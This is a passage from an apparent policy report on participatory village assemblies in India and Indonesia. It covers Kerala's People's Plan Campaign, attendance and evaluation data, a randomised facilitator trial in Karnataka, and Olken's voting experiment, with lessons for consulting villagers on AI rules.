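Land inequality made party favouritism much worse. Markussen measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every household has the same amount of land and close to 1 if one household has it all. Where the Gini was below about 0.4, members of the president's party had no advantage. Markussen's estimates imply an advantage of about 13 points at the survey average of 0.63 and 21 points at 0.78. Poor people with rich neighbours need a patron more, and the rich can better afford to be one. Average schooling and wealth made no clear difference once Markussen accounted for inequality.

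Ban and Rao found that in villages where more than 57 percent of people could read, large landowners did not have the advantage they had elsewhere and got less discussion time than others. These villages were probably concentrated in Kerala, the most literate of the four states, so other features of Kerala may explain some of the difference. More literate villages were also more likely to hold the meeting at all.

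The time spent on large landowners' priorities also fell when the block development officer, a senior official who controls money and staff for a group of councils, attended the meeting. Sending this officer is a cheap way to limit landowners' control of the discussion, but officials already do most of the talking, and villagers may be reluctant to criticise a government computer system in front of the person who runs it.

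Meeting transcripts alone can be misleading about who gains from reserved presidencies. Landowners' priorities were more likely to come up where the presidency was reserved for women or lower castes, and landowners had no such advantage elsewhere. Ban and Rao suspect that new presidents from weaker groups find it harder to restrain powerful neighbours in public. But in the three states other than Kerala, a president from the Scheduled Castes or Tribes made households from those groups 7 percentage points more likely to get a government-funded house, toilet, or water or electricity connection. Only about 7 percent of all households had received one.

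Party competition can help or hurt the poor. In West Bengal, Bardhan and Mookherjee found more pro-poor land reform where the two main political blocs had nearly equal votes. A close contest gives each side a reason to please the many poor voters. But parties also need people to campaign for them, and Markussen argues that giving cards to loyal members is a way to reward them. A close election may therefore help the poor as a group but hurt poor families who don't belong to a party.

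Making lists public is the usual remedy for capture of benefits, but it works only if somebody can check them. At Mahant Maniyari, reading the list aloud exposed one set of invented projects but not others, depending on who was in the audience. Where the gram sabha's list is binding, as in Karnataka, labourers have a reason to attend when an official reads the names. The organisers of an AI consultation could read their summary back to the village before sending it to a ministry. They would need to make sure the people whose views it reports were present, and record what those people disputed.

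## How Kerala tied assemblies to money

Villagers have little reason to attend a gram sabha that decides nothing. In August 1996 Kerala, then a state of about 31 million people on India's south-west coast, began to give its assemblies a say in public spending. A coalition led by the Communist Party of India (Marxist), or CPI(M), had just returned to office. Its programme, the People's Plan Campaign, passed a large share of the state's development budget to local councils and required them to plan the spending with the public.

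The state promised local governments 35 to 40 percent of its plan funds, the part of the budget meant for development. Isaac's *Campaign for Democratic Decentralisation in Kerala* (2000) gives the 1997–98 total as Rs 10.25 billion, or about Rs 330 per resident. Nearly three decades later, central grants to India's rural councils were still only about Rs 400 a person, without adjusting for inflation. Isaac, an economist on the State Planning Board, was the campaign's chief architect. He had good reason to praise it, so the faults he admits are more believable.

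In 1996–97 Kerala gave local bodies Rs 2.12 billion to begin planning, but none of them prepared a plan. Most divided the money equally among their members, who spent it mainly on roads. The state therefore made a plan a condition of the grant. It also ignored the usual advice to train officials and strengthen councils before trusting them with money. Isaac argues that governments seldom complete those preparations, so the transfer happens only on paper.

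### From a ward meeting to a well

A group of families who wanted a public well would first ask for it at the gram sabha, which in Kerala is an assembly of one ward. An average village council covered about 25,000 people in eleven wards. Volunteers publicised the meetings, and in Kudayathur, a small council in Idukki district, they held processions and visited every household, according to *Reproduction of institutions through people's practices* (Rajesh, 2010).

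Many villagers are afraid to speak in front of even 200 people, so after a short joint session the assembly divided into groups by subject, such as farming or education. One or two trained facilitators led each group, using a list of one to two dozen questions that they kept to themselves and adapted to the place. Many people had objected that prepared questions would put ideas into villagers' heads. Isaac answered that there was too little time to leave everything to spontaneity. The families would ask for their well in one of these groups, which would report it as one of the ward's "felt needs".

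Over the following months, 75 to 100 trained people in each locality compared such requests with what the area had. They collected government records, walked across the land noting its soil, water and vegetation, and wrote a short local history. They then published a development report of 75 to 100 pages, which might recommend cleaning a pond that would serve more families than the well. A development seminar settled such differences. The gram sabha groups elected most of its delegates, equal numbers of women and men, who received the report in advance. Local officials and invited experts also took part.

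A task force of about ten people then wrote up the project. An elected councillor chaired it, and an official from the relevant department kept its records. Members had to state who would benefit, what each part would cost, who would do the work and how others could check it.

The council then chose among the finished projects. State guidelines told rural councils to put 40 to 50 percent of their allocation into productive work such as farming, 30 to 40 percent into social services and at most 30 percent into roads and other public works. The state also advised them to set aside 10 percent of the plan for programmes aimed at women, and gave them separate funds for the Scheduled Castes and Tribes. The council could still reject the well because the law left the decision to the elected members. Chaudhuri and Heller (2003) report in *The Plasticity of Participation* that some councils followed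 their assemblies much more closely than others. But a councillor who dropped a popular request would have to do so in front of people who had seen the minutes, the report and the project document.

Experts checked the project last. The councils produced more than 100,000 projects, and a sample review found that many were technically unsound. The state recruited over 4,000 volunteers, including retired engineers and other professionals, who promised at least one day a week. The volunteers could correct the well's design or estimated cost, but they could not replace the well with a project they preferred. A district committee then gave formal approval, and the well's future users could form a committee to build it instead of hiring a contractor.

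The gram sabha also ranked the applicants for houses, latrines and livestock, using criteria the council had to publicise. If there was no rational way to choose, it could draw lots, provided everyone had agreed beforehand.

The campaign depended on extensive training. The state trained about 600 lead trainers for nearly twenty days each, nearly 12,000 district trainers for ten days and more than 100,000 local people for at least five days. This comes to over 500 person-days of training for each of Kerala's 1,214 local governments.

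### Who came, and who counted them

Chaudhuri and Heller studied attendance in all 990 village councils. Each ward kept a register of those who came to its gram sabha, and the State Planning Board, which also ran the campaign, collected and coded the registers. Chaudhuri and Heller think deliberate inflation of the figures is unlikely because nobody's funding or job depended on turnout.

| First gram sabha of the year | 1996 | 1997 |
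|---|---|---|
| People attending | 1,736,865 | 1,784,847 |
| Share of rural voters (estimate) | 10.3% | 10.6% |
| Women's share of those attending | 28.4% | 40.8% |
| Scheduled Castes' and Tribes' share | 6.3% | 17.2% |

Total attendance was steady, but the mix of people who came changed a lot. Women's attendance rose by about 235,000, while men's fell by about 187,000, or 15 percent. The Scheduled Castes and Tribes, who made up 11.9 percent of the rural population, were over-represented at the assemblies in the second year.

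Other published counts are similar. Isaac reports about 2.5 million people in the first round, or about 180 per meeting. That implies nearly 14,000 meetings, but there were about 11,000 rural wards, so Isaac's total probably includes towns. The Indian magazine Frontline gives a turnout of 11.4 percent in its review of a book about the campaign by Isaac and the anthropologist Richard Franke. Chaudhuri and Heller have little doubt that Kerala had the highest participation of any Indian state. Even so, a tenth of voters is half the turnout Haryana now requires at the third attempt to hold an assembly.

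The rise among the Scheduled Castes and Tribes is probably smaller than it looks. In 1996 over a third of the councils recorded no participants from these groups. The average council had about 1,750 people at its assemblies, so many clerks probably did not record caste. If those councils are left out, the groups' share in 1996 was nearer 10 percent than 6 percent. A rise from there to 17 percent is still large for a single year.

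Chaudhuri and Heller compared three explanations for why turnout varied from almost nothing to about 25 percent of residents. The first is that some communities have long-standing habits of trust and cooperation. The second is that people weigh the benefits of attending against the trouble of going. The third is that parties and movements organise people who would otherwise stay away. Chaudhuri and Heller estimated how first-year turnout related to each council's size, literacy, occupations and ruling party, holding the other characteristics constant.

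Turnout was about 3.5 percent lower where the population was 10 percent larger, as expected if people think their voice counts for less in a bigger crowd. It was about 15 percent higher in councils controlled by the CPI(M) than in those controlled by the rival Congress party, a difference of roughly one resident in every hundred. Literacy made the largest difference to the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, whose attendance rate was nearly 30 percent higher where literacy was 10 percent higher, though gaps in the caste records make this figure uncertain. Kerala's historical regions, which had different rulers before 1956, accounted for less than 5 percent of the variation, which is evidence against long-standing habits as the explanation.

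None of these characteristics explained much of the change between 1996 and 1997. Chaudhuri and Heller conclude that organising did, but they reached this conclusion by elimination because they had no measure of organising. After the first year the Planning Board expanded its training for women and the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, and activists formed women's neighbourhood groups in hundreds of councils. Campaign organisers often gave a simpler reason, that women and the Scheduled Castes and Tribes were more likely to receive benefits in the second year. Isaac says that real spending on the Scheduled Castes and Tribes rose by 30 to 40 percent. The difference between these explanations matters because a consultation on AI rules could copy the organising but not the benefits.

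### Services improved more than incomes

The best-known evaluation is *Building Local Democracy* (Heller, Harilal and Chaudhuri, 2007). The researchers planned more than 900 interviews in 85 randomly selected councils. They chose people who knew the council's work, including politicians from both sides, officials, task force members and leaders of unions, women's groups and caste organisations. Interviewers asked whether each service had improved or deteriorated because of the campaign, and over 800 people answered. Heller breaks down the answers by type of respondent in *Deepening Democracy*.

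| Share who saw an improvement | All respondents | Local heads of the ruling party | Local heads of the main opposition party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing for the poor | 99% | 100% | 95% |
| Child care | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| Drinking water | 90% | 92% | 79% |
| Sanitation | 90% | 92% | 78% |
| Primary health care | 90% | 88% | 80% |
| Primary education | 82% | 88% | 66% |

Most of these respondents had a stake in the campaign because they had run it, sat on its committees or led organisations that received its money. The survey did not sample ordinary villagers. The most useful answers therefore come from opposition leaders, most of whom reported an improvement even though they had a political reason to deny it.

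The campaign began everywhere in Kerala at once, so there are no villages without it to use for comparison, and some services might have improved anyway. Construction and use figures support the respondents on housing and sanitation. Isaac reports 98,494 new houses and 240,307 latrines in two years. DMEO's *Decentralized Planning Experience in Kerala*, a central government evaluation based on fieldwork in 2004, found that 81 percent of the houses were occupied and 93 percent of the latrines were in use. On health, *Social Movements and Health* concludes that the campaign largely met its goals, although many communities had too little experience to draft effective projects.

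The results for incomes are much weaker. About 73 percent of Heller's respondents said income and employment had improved, but only 10 percent saw a significant improvement. Among the recipients DMEO asked, only 7.6 percent of those who got help with self-employment could support their families on the proceeds, and 6.5 percent of those who received animals had a considerable and lasting gain in income. About 69 percent of the intended users of the irrigation projects could not irrigate from them at all. Projects run by state departments did little better, so villagers' involvement probably did not cause the failure. Farming depends on prices, water and expert advice that a ward meeting cannot supply.

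Respondents disagreed most about who chose benefit recipients. Overall, 44 percent said the gram sabha had the most influence, but the share was 63 percent among ruling-party council members and 29 percent among local opposition leaders. Even the lowest figure is well above the 9 percent that Besley, Pande and Rao found for ration cards in the southern states, though the two surveys asked about different benefits.

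### Women in the plan and in the room

Councils found ways round the women's earmark in its first year. Some counted half the cost of a road as spending on women because half its users would be women. Others asked women for contributions or loans they could not afford. Isaac reports that in the second year every district spent more than 10 percent on women's programmes and fewer councils used such accounting. According to Heller, women held about 30 percent of task force places.

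Chaudhuri and Heller found that women's turnout was higher where literacy was higher. It was lower where the same population was spread over a larger area, probably because a longer journey cost women more money or did more harm to their reputations. Turnout was nearly a fifth higher in CPI(M) councils than in Congress ones. In councils run by the Muslim League, it rose only from 3.3 to 3.6 percent of women between the two years, compared with a rise from 4.2 to 6.0 percent across the state. Chaudhuri and Heller attribute this to restrictions on Muslim women's activity outside the home, but the League opposed the campaign and may also have done less to invite women.

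Gibson (2012), in *Making redistributive direct democracy matter*, studied women's participation in gram sabhas using a stratified random sample of 72 local governments where these assemblies were active. Local development was strongly linked to women's participation, and Gibson found no support for older explanations such as left-wing rule, state spending or the number of women in office. The result is encouraging, but women may also attend more often in places that are already doing well. Because the sample left out inactive assemblies, the study cannot show what women's attendance achieves where assemblies hardly function.

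The finding about women in office seems to conflict with evidence from West Bengal, where villages with reserved presidencies got more water. The Kerala evidence cannot settle the matter, because people whom Chaudhuri and Heller interviewed said that politics had influenced which councils were reserved, though officials were supposed to choose them at random.

Feminist critics accept that the campaign took gender seriously by the standards of Kerala politics, but object to how it did so. *Modernity with democracy?* asks why the campaign addressed some forms of gender justice and excluded others, when political parties had never shown much concern for the subject. It answers by tracing how Kerala's parties and associations kept women at the margins during the twentieth century. It also notes that earlier reports broadly agreed the campaign had done little to change the misogyny of political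 life.

The meetings in Kudayathur fit this criticism. Women attended in large numbers, mostly through their neighbourhood groups, but a former leader of the groups told Rajesh that they rarely discussed the special plan for women, apart from loan funds for the groups. In DMEO's survey, however, 70 percent of women said they could express their needs at the gram sabha "to a great extent". Both may be true, since a woman can express a need, such as a latrine, without being consulted on the use of the women's fund.

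### Party, class and thin plans

Opposition parties complained that the CPI(M) ran the campaign for its own benefit. According to Frontline, they believed it exercised influence through the facilitators and expert committees. Isaac concedes that in most places the majority at a gram sabha supported the ward representative's party, but argues that rivalry in Kerala is so intense that somebody would object to any manipulation. That is only a partial defence, because rivals who do not attend cannot object. In DMEO's survey of 460 household heads, only 52 percent were satisfied with how people were chosen for benefits. Of those dissatisfied, 72 percent said that people close to council members got preference.

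Richer people largely stopped coming to the meetings, so they did not take them over. According to DMEO, 34 percent of Scheduled Caste household heads attended the assemblies of June and July 2004, compared with 14.7 percent of those outside the disadvantaged categories. Leaders of two caste associations in Kudayathur told Rajesh that their better-off members thought of the gram sabha as a place where poor people went to get things. Isaac thinks their absence protects against elite capture. It also makes the meetings a less reliable guide to what the whole village thinks, and means that people who might have asked about schools or the council's budget are not there.

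Discussion in the assemblies also narrowed. Of the well-informed local people DMEO consulted, 88 percent said that participants overwhelmingly pursued individual benefits. Isaac reports that most meetings lasted less than two or three hours, too short for the agenda, although Chaudhuri and Heller report five to seven hours.

The plans were often weak. Isaac admits that many projects were slightly altered versions of old departmental schemes, and that councils kept dividing money equally between wards, which the campaign was meant to end. Only 8 percent of the task force members in DMEO's study felt that they had fully taken local resources into account. Haste made this worse, because after delays and a national election, most councils had four months in 1998 to spend the first year's money. Some moved it into other accounts so that it would look spent.

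Contractors also got into the users' committees that were supposed to replace them. According to Frontline's review, Isaac and Franke judged that only a quarter of the committees worked as genuine participatory bodies. Isaac still thinks the system wasted less than the old one. By his reckoning, no more than half the estimated cost of public works became actual assets under the old system.

### After the campaign

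The Congress-led coalition that governed from 2001 to 2006 renamed the programme the Kerala Development Programme and gave officials a larger role, but kept most of the institutions and the funding. Kudayathur is an informative case because the money continued after the campaign ended.

Rajesh read the council's minutes and interviewed 55 local politicians, task force members and activists in 2009. Attendance at each ward meeting was about 175 to 225 at the start of the campaign, 150 to 175 by the end, and usually 50 to 70 by 2009. The council had gone from eight wards to twelve, so each meeting drew from a smaller population. Total attendance per round fell by about 55 percent, a smaller drop than in attendance per meeting.

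Volunteers had once invited people house by house, but many left when the government changed. One volunteer said the new council had removed them from their posts, while a Congress leader said left-wing activists had walked out for political reasons. The women's groups and the ward member took over the invitations, and the discussion groups merged or disappeared. A council member admitted that members often left the minutes open after the meeting and added signatures and decisions later. The registers that Chaudhuri and Heller used date from the campaign's first two years, when turnout was well above the minimum and members had less reason to add signatures afterwards.

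Kudayathur is only one of 990 councils, but the decline in attendance began early and affected others too. Isaac called the falling attendance of 1997 to 1999 "disturbing", and DMEO found that 36 percent of household heads had not attended any gram sabha since 1997–98. That share ranged from 16 to 74 percent across the nine councils in its sample. Kerala still compares well with Karnataka, where only a third of households had ever sent anyone to one by 2017.

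Kerala's councils were still strong by Indian standards in 2025, judging by the official ranking and the near absence of husbands acting in place of elected women. Neither finding shows how many villagers still come to the assemblies, or whether anyone there discusses more than the benefit lists.

The central government's yearly People's Plan Campaign has the same name as Kerala's, but it does not require states to hand over a third of their own plan funds. A village may therefore hold a People's Plan meeting with very little money to allocate.

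### What Kerala already had

Kerala had advantages that most of India lacked. *Gender and Decentralization in Kerala* (2024) reports that in 1991, 86.2 percent of Kerala's women could read, compared with 39 percent across India, and 13 of every 1,000 infants died, compared with 80. Land reform had weakened the landlords. A union linked to the CPI(M) claimed over a million of the state's roughly two million farm labourers as members. Two party coalitions had alternated in power for decades, so each had to compete for poor voters.

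Kerala also had the Kerala Sastra Sahitya Parishad, or People's Science Movement, an association of some 50,000 members, mainly teachers and civil servants. It was active in almost every village and had been running local development experiments for twenty-five years. The Planning Board drew on those experiments when it designed the campaign, and many facilitators came from the movement. A ministry could not build a similar organisation in time for a consultation.

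But these advantages alone had not produced working assemblies. A state committee recommended strong local government in 1958, but Kerala did not build it, as the Government of Kerala acknowledges. After the 1995 council elections, most councils either held no gram sabha or failed to get the fifty people they needed. Kerala's houses are scattered, and the state has little tradition of village meetings. Attendance rose fourfold within about a year, once the state had offered money and sent out volunteers.

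Money and public organising both seem to have been necessary. In 1996–97 councils had money but no organised public planning, and they produced no plans. In Kudayathur the money continued after the volunteers left, but the meetings shrank.

Other states could copy much of the procedure. They could use small groups, give facilitators prompts, announce the budget in advance and let experts correct a project but not replace it. All of this would work without a communist party or a science movement. Literacy is harder to replace, because even within Kerala, members of the Scheduled Castes and Tribes attended assemblies less often where fewer people could read.

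Poorer states may do better with a single, simple entitlement. Heller describes one in Madhya Pradesh, in central India, that let any village council request a primary school without a development report or a task force. The scheme's schools taught two million children, and their teachers were absent less often.

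## What assemblies change

Kerala's campaign reached every village, which left none for comparison. For gram sabhas in general, researchers could compare poor families in villages that had held one with poor families in villages that had not, because many southern councils failed to hold them.

### Villages that meet and villages that don't

Besley, Pande and Rao (2005) made this comparison in *Participatory democracy in action*, using survey data from the southern states. They found that disadvantaged people were the most likely to attend, and that villages which held the meeting directed welfare benefits more towards their neediest groups. In later work that Manjula quotes, the same economists wrote that a meeting might do this because villagers may know better than their councillors which families are in need, and because councillors who have to face the village have less room to favour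 their friends.

The result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because elected officials largely decided which villages met, so the choice was not random. A president who calls a meeting may also take more care with the welfare list. More literate villages were also more likely to meet, and people who can read can check the list themselves. *The Anatomy of Failure* (Ananthpur, Malik and Rao, 2014) concludes that the 2005 analysis cannot establish cause. Vijayendra Rao co-wrote both papers.

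It is also odd that the meetings would improve the lists, since they seldom made the final choice of who received a ration card. If they did help, it must have been mainly through publicity, because officials knew that neighbours might hear the names. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the meetings had no effect and conscientious councils both held them and wrote fair lists.

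Studies of individual villagers have a similar problem. According to Manjula, a 2013 study by Elumalai Kannan found that people in Karnataka who took part in gram sabhas had better access to supplies from the agriculture department. But farmers motivated enough to attend are probably also more likely to visit the department's office. Rajasekhar, Kurosaki, Manjula and Mori (2025) extended this research to ward sabhas and public goods. Public goods are harder to study by comparing individuals, because a road serves villagers whether or not they attended.

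In *Public Resource Allocation through Grassroots Democratic Institutions*, Das and Das (2018) studied who took part in 30 panchayats in the north-eastern state of Assam, who received benefits, and whether participants received more. They found no overwhelming elite capture. One of their methods was a Heckman model, which tries to correct for hidden differences between people who select themselves into a group and everybody else. The correction is reliable only if its assumptions about why people attend are right, and random selection avoids the need for those assumptions.

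### Two years of help for fifty councils

Ananthpur and colleagues chose at random which village councils in north Karnataka would get help with their meetings, so any later differences between the councils that got help and those that didn't should be due only to the help or to chance. The region was poor and dry, and about 60 percent of people could read. The Nizam of Hyderabad had ruled much of it for centuries, and landlords still had great power. In a village that the researchers call Kirkhalli, one man owned nearly 380 acres and presided over the local bank and the main temple. He had lost an election in 2001, but people widely regarded him as the power behind the council.

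The trial tested whether Kerala's campaign would work in a place more like the rest of India. North Karnataka already had the money. Since 2005, several government schemes had raised a typical council's budget from about Rs 200,000 a year to about Rs 4 million, though the rise was nearer sevenfold in the ten councils that the researchers followed most closely. The region lacked the organising, which the state's training institute for rural development tried to supply.

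Ananthpur and colleagues took 100 councils from the poorest parts of five districts and picked 50 at random for the programme. In the first week, a pair of facilitators visited every neighbourhood and held ward sabhas. They taught people how to plan together, how to read the council's budget and minutes, and what they had a right to know. The week ended with a special gram sabha, which set the village's priorities and ratified them as a Village Action Plan. The facilitators then met local officials, who agreed to provide money and technical help for the plan's projects. Over the next two years, the facilitators returned for about two days a month. They made sure gram sabhas took place on schedule, followed up on the plan, and helped villagers who needed to see an official.

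The institute had 38 facilitators and a budget of Rs 5 million for the two years, or Rs 100,000 per council. In the second year it needed staff for other regions, so it cut the number of facilitators per council from two to one. Kerala's campaign had trained people on a far larger scale.

### A null result

Interviewers visited 4,000 households in 200 villages in late 2007 and found 3,545 of them again two years later. Ananthpur and colleagues then calculated how much more each outcome had changed in villages with facilitators than in villages without them.

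| Households that | 2007, all villages | 2009, all villages | Extra change with facilitators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had attended a gram or ward sabha | 11% | 26% | +3.3 points |
| Had heard of these meetings | 20% | 56% | +3.0 points |
| Had heard of the rural jobs scheme | 24% | 61% | +4.1 points |
| Could name their ward member or president | 61% | 78% | −5.6 points |
| Had a ration card for poor families | 53% | 85% | +4.7 points |
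| Thought the president responsive to needs | 27% | 21% | +4.8 points |

Attendance more than doubled with or without the programme, most likely because councils had new money and benefits to hand out. The differences in the last column are all small enough to be due to chance. Despite the higher attendance, people became less likely to think the president was responsive.

The same is true of roads, schools, wells and wages. Of the 45 outcomes the researchers report, five differed between the groups at the usual threshold of statistical significance, and chance alone would produce two or three. Villages with facilitators gained hand pumps but fell behind on new roads and government schools. Those villages happened to be building more roads at the start, so some of the gap in roads is probably a return to normal. Only a rise of about 10 percent in men's farm wages held up in a stricter analysis.

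The trial had a flaw that may hide a real effect on attendance. In some villages, facilitators began work before interviewers had finished the first survey. That survey found that 12 percent of households in the programme villages had attended an assembly, compared with 9 percent elsewhere, and Ananthpur and colleagues think the early training was the likely reason. If so, their method treated part of the programme's effect as a pre-existing difference. Adding the starting gap of 3.2 points to the later gain of 3.3 gives a difference of about 6.5 points by 2009. That would be a worthwhile increase, though much smaller than the rise that happened without the programme. The programme would still have failed in its larger aim, because services in the two groups of villages remained much the same.

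### What the investigators saw

Ananthpur and colleagues also assigned an investigator to each of ten councils, five with facilitators and five without. Most were graduates from the region who lived in or near the village. They reported monthly for three years, and a smaller team continued for a fourth. Their roughly 400 reports describe changes that a questionnaire about roads and meetings could not detect.

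The clearest contrast is between two disputes over water. In Dangehalli, which had no facilitators, road builders damaged the drinking water pipe in 2007. Upper-caste women organised a strike, and their representative in the state assembly released Rs 180,000 for the repair. The money was held up at district level. The investigators found that a council member who was also a contractor wanted a further Rs 20,000 before work started. The president refused to approve the extra money and lost a vote of no confidence, and the repair went ahead. Two years later another pipe broke. Activists blocked the road and the police intervened, but the village was still waiting for a repair a year later.

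In Utsavahalli, villagers at the facilitators' gram sabha asked for a new water tank because the old one stood next to a school and looked ready to collapse. The council could not afford it. The facilitators persuaded a passing government engineer to join a school committee meeting, where the engineer advised members on what resolution to pass and where to send it. The facilitators also persuaded the village medical officer to test the groundwater, which was unfit to drink. Then they asked the head of the village's traditional council, an informal body of elders with good political connections, to approach the district for money. The district granted Rs 1.2 million. Politicians argued over who should get the contract, and the tank came into full use only in March 2011.

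The interviewers made their last visit in late 2009, so the survey results could not include the tank. They also left out what happened in Kotehalli, where the facilitators had done a poor job. The state, unaware that the village already had a plan, sent another organisation to write one. Its staff spoke little of the local language, skipped some hamlets and consulted a handful of people. Villagers who had seen the earlier process refused to cooperate. This suggests that even a badly run consultation can raise people's expectations of the next one.

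Most of the facilitators did much less than those in Utsavahalli. Only two of the five councils had good facilitators, several of whom had been activists. In Kotehalli, facilitators sat in an empty council office and refused to meet a youth group that wanted advice. Kirkhalli had ten different facilitators in two years. The first pair began to build a network of women's groups, but a later pair did not know the network existed, and it fell apart. The work was also dangerous in places. Somebody offered facilitators a bag of money to stop talking about citizen participation, and the investigators recorded murders and assaults connected with village politics.

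The evidence that poor facilitation explains the null result is thin, though the explanation is convincing. It comes from only five councils, and the investigators knew which ones had the programme. When Ananthpur and colleagues added facilitators' characteristics to the statistical analysis of the whole sample, these explained nothing further, which they suggest is because there was too little effect to explain. Alternatively, a good facilitator may make a village more orderly without making it better supplied.

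The successes mostly faded when the facilitators left. In Utsavahalli nobody finished demolishing the old tank, and villagers blamed the facilitators' absence. Ananthpur and colleagues conclude that even the best facilitators had acted as local leaders, when their job was to help villagers become leaders.

Differences between facilitators are a serious difficulty for anyone planning to consult villagers about AI. Ananthpur and colleagues cite an experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe, a small African island state, where researchers randomly assigned discussion leaders to local forums in a national consultation. The leaders' characteristics accounted for most of the variation in the quality of the discussions. If one village worries about surveillance and its neighbour about jobs, the reason may be who ran each meeting. Organisers could assign facilitators to villages at random and publish the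 assignments, so that analysts can separate the facilitators' influence from differences between villages.

### Ballots in place of meetings

A meeting may change what people think of a decision without changing the decision. The best test comes from Indonesia, where researchers changed how villages chose while the choices stayed the same. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) reports an experiment in a national programme that used a World Bank loan to pay for small building projects in about 15,000 villages a year. Each village put forward two proposals, a general one and one that only women chose. Normally, hamlets nominated projects and sent representatives to two village meetings, which picked one project each. Villages averaged 2,200 inhabitants, and about 48 people attended a typical meeting, most of them officials, neighbourhood heads or representatives of village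 groups.

Olken randomly assigned 49 villages on three islands either to this procedure or to a direct vote on the projects the hamlets had nominated. Each ballot showed a picture of every project, and nearly every hamlet had its own polling station. Voting took about ten minutes, compared with three hours for a meeting, a difference that matters to people who depend on daily wages. On average, 807 people voted in each village, or 79 percent of those eligible.

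| Type of project chosen | General: meeting | General: vote | Women's: meeting | Women's: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road or bridge | 61% | 59% | 32% | 47% |
| Water or sanitation | 13% | 12% | 26% | 35% |
| Irrigation | 19% | 24% | 29% | 12% |
| Other | 6% | 6% | 13% | 6% |

For the general project, meetings of local notables chose almost the same mix as votes in which four-fifths of the electorate took part. The women's votes produced more roads and less irrigation than their meetings did, but with so few villages these shifts could be due to chance. The location of the women's projects did change, with votes putting them in poorer hamlets more often than meetings did. This suggests that poorer women had been losing out in the meetings.

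But the women's votes also moved the type of project closer to what village leaders wanted. Olken's explanation is that better-off people dominated the nominations in the poorer hamlets, so the wider vote was still limited to a narrow list of options. Poor women then voted for whatever their own hamlet had on the ballot, because a second-best project nearby was more useful to them than their ideal project two kilometres away.

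People's opinions of the process changed far more than the projects did. In villages that had voted, the share of people who said the project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher, and the share satisfied with the programme was 13 points higher. People there were also more likely to call the choice fair, to know what the project was, and to say they would contribute labour to it.

Villagers seem to have been happier with the projects because they took part in choosing them, rather than because the projects were better. Olken found that the gains in satisfaction hardly shrank when he accounted for the project's type, whether it was in the respondent's hamlet, and whether it was the one the respondent preferred. Men were happier with the general project, which they had voted on, but hardly any happier with the women's project, which they had not. Approval of the village head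 and the country's president did not change, so people were not just feeling better about government.

Campaigning before the vote is another possible explanation. One village head had planned to steer the meeting towards a hamlet whose support he needed at the next election. When he learned there would be a vote, he persuaded a second hamlet to back the same project and promised to lobby for a road for them later. Villagers in the voting villages were 34 percentage points more likely to report somebody had tried to win their support. Olken found almost no sign of gifts or parties for voters, but promises of future roads are harder to detect.

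Before the programme decided which proposals to fund, Olken's interviewers asked villagers how satisfied they were. The programme later funded only about a quarter of the proposals, and villagers whose projects were never funded might have answered differently a year later. One respondent in five came from the attendance list of an earlier programme meeting.

In the poorer villages, the gain in perceived fairness was about twice the average, while in the better-off ones it was close to zero. A public vote on AI rules might therefore please people most in the places that organisers find hardest to reach. The same evidence is a reason to be cautious about judging a consultation by how much participants liked it. A ministry or a company could write the options itself, hold a well-run vote, and be rated highly for fairness while doing what it would have done anyway. To find out whether people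 had influence, researchers need to compare the decision with what the decision-maker intended beforehand, so organisers should publish their preferred rule before they consult the public.

### Participation that somebody else starts

The Karnataka and Indonesian experiments both tested induced participation. Mansuri and Rao (2013), in *Can Participation Be Induced?*, report that the World Bank put nearly $80 billion into local participatory projects over about a decade. Villagers organised the strike at Dangehalli and the labourers' union in Bihar themselves.

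Participation that people organise themselves and participation that officials organise each have a typical weakness. People who organise themselves have a grievance and the will to pursue it, but in north Karnataka their protests usually won a temporary repair and then subsided. Officials can organise people in thousands of villages, but they must work to a timetable and a budget, and the people they invite may not see the point. In Karnataka, the question people asked facilitators most often was how they would benefit from attending a gram sabha.

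Induced participation easily becomes a formality. Karnataka has put village councils and water and sanitation committees in charge of piped water. J-PAL's *The Role of Governance in Maintaining Local Public Goods* reports that researchers making preliminary visits found working committees in only one village in five. The visits were not a representative survey, but people in these villages care about drinking water more than almost anything else. They would have less reason to take part in committees on AI.

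Other experiments have mostly found small effects. Ananthpur and colleagues cite one in rural India where giving village school committees information about school performance did not improve the schools. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, a radio talk show that encouraged discussion got listeners talking but left them less tolerant and more preoccupied with grievances. Researchers who study cases in depth tend to be more hopeful. A study of the Indonesian programme that Olken examined found that its meetings made local conflicts less likely to turn violent, largely because people accepted decisions reached through consultation.

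Trials and case studies may disagree partly because a trial averages results across good and bad facilitators, while a case study can follow one good facilitator for years. Hopeful case studies may also describe places that were already doing well. An organiser with one chance to consult 200 villages should plan for the average result found in trials.

Brazil's participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how their city spends part of its money, falls between the two kinds of participation. Governments start it, but it often depends on existing neighbourhood associations. Baiocchi, Heller and Silva (2011) studied what happened when places adopted it. As Ananthpur and colleagues summarise the study, much depended on local conditions, and the state had to help create an environment in which associations could grow. Creating that environment takes longer than a consultation period.

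### Somebody who has to answer

In most of these cases, villagers got results when an official above the village had a reason to respond to them. The political scientist Jonathan Fox called this arrangement a "sandwich" in a study of a Mexican food programme. Senior officials press from above, and organised citizens from below, on the local officials and landlords in between.

In the Karnataka trial, villagers helped make plans, but nobody above the local officials checked that they carried them out. The officials signed agreements to support the plans and then routinely broke them without consequences. Some were taking a share of the money from construction contracts. Villagers who had followed the whole procedure had no way to enforce the result. Pressure from above could help, as it did in Kirkhalli, where the council had not met for months because of a quarrel over land. The facilitators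 reported this to the senior official of the subdistrict, who warned the council secretary that officials would come from the state capital and promised to attend in person. The council met after six months of effort by the facilitators.

An earlier Indonesian experiment by Olken supports the same conclusion. He assigned some villages to an outside audit of their spending and encouraged people in others to attend meetings where officials accounted for the money. The audits reduced corruption far more than the meetings did. Kerala had also applied pressure from above by requiring a plan as a condition of the grant.

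Ananthpur and colleagues therefore want future programmes to combine pressure from above and below. Kumar draws the same lesson in *Understanding the Failure of a Randomized Trial to Deepen Democracy*, arguing that senior officials must be part of the change or local elites will reverse it. The lesson is probably right, but it has been tested less rigorously than its frequent repetition suggests. None of these experiments required officials to reply in some villages but not in others. The failure in Karnataka could also be explained by low literacy, too few facilitators, or a large increase in funding that changed every village so much that two days of help a month made no difference. The Indonesian audits worked without any public discussion, so they could equally support using auditors instead of meetings.

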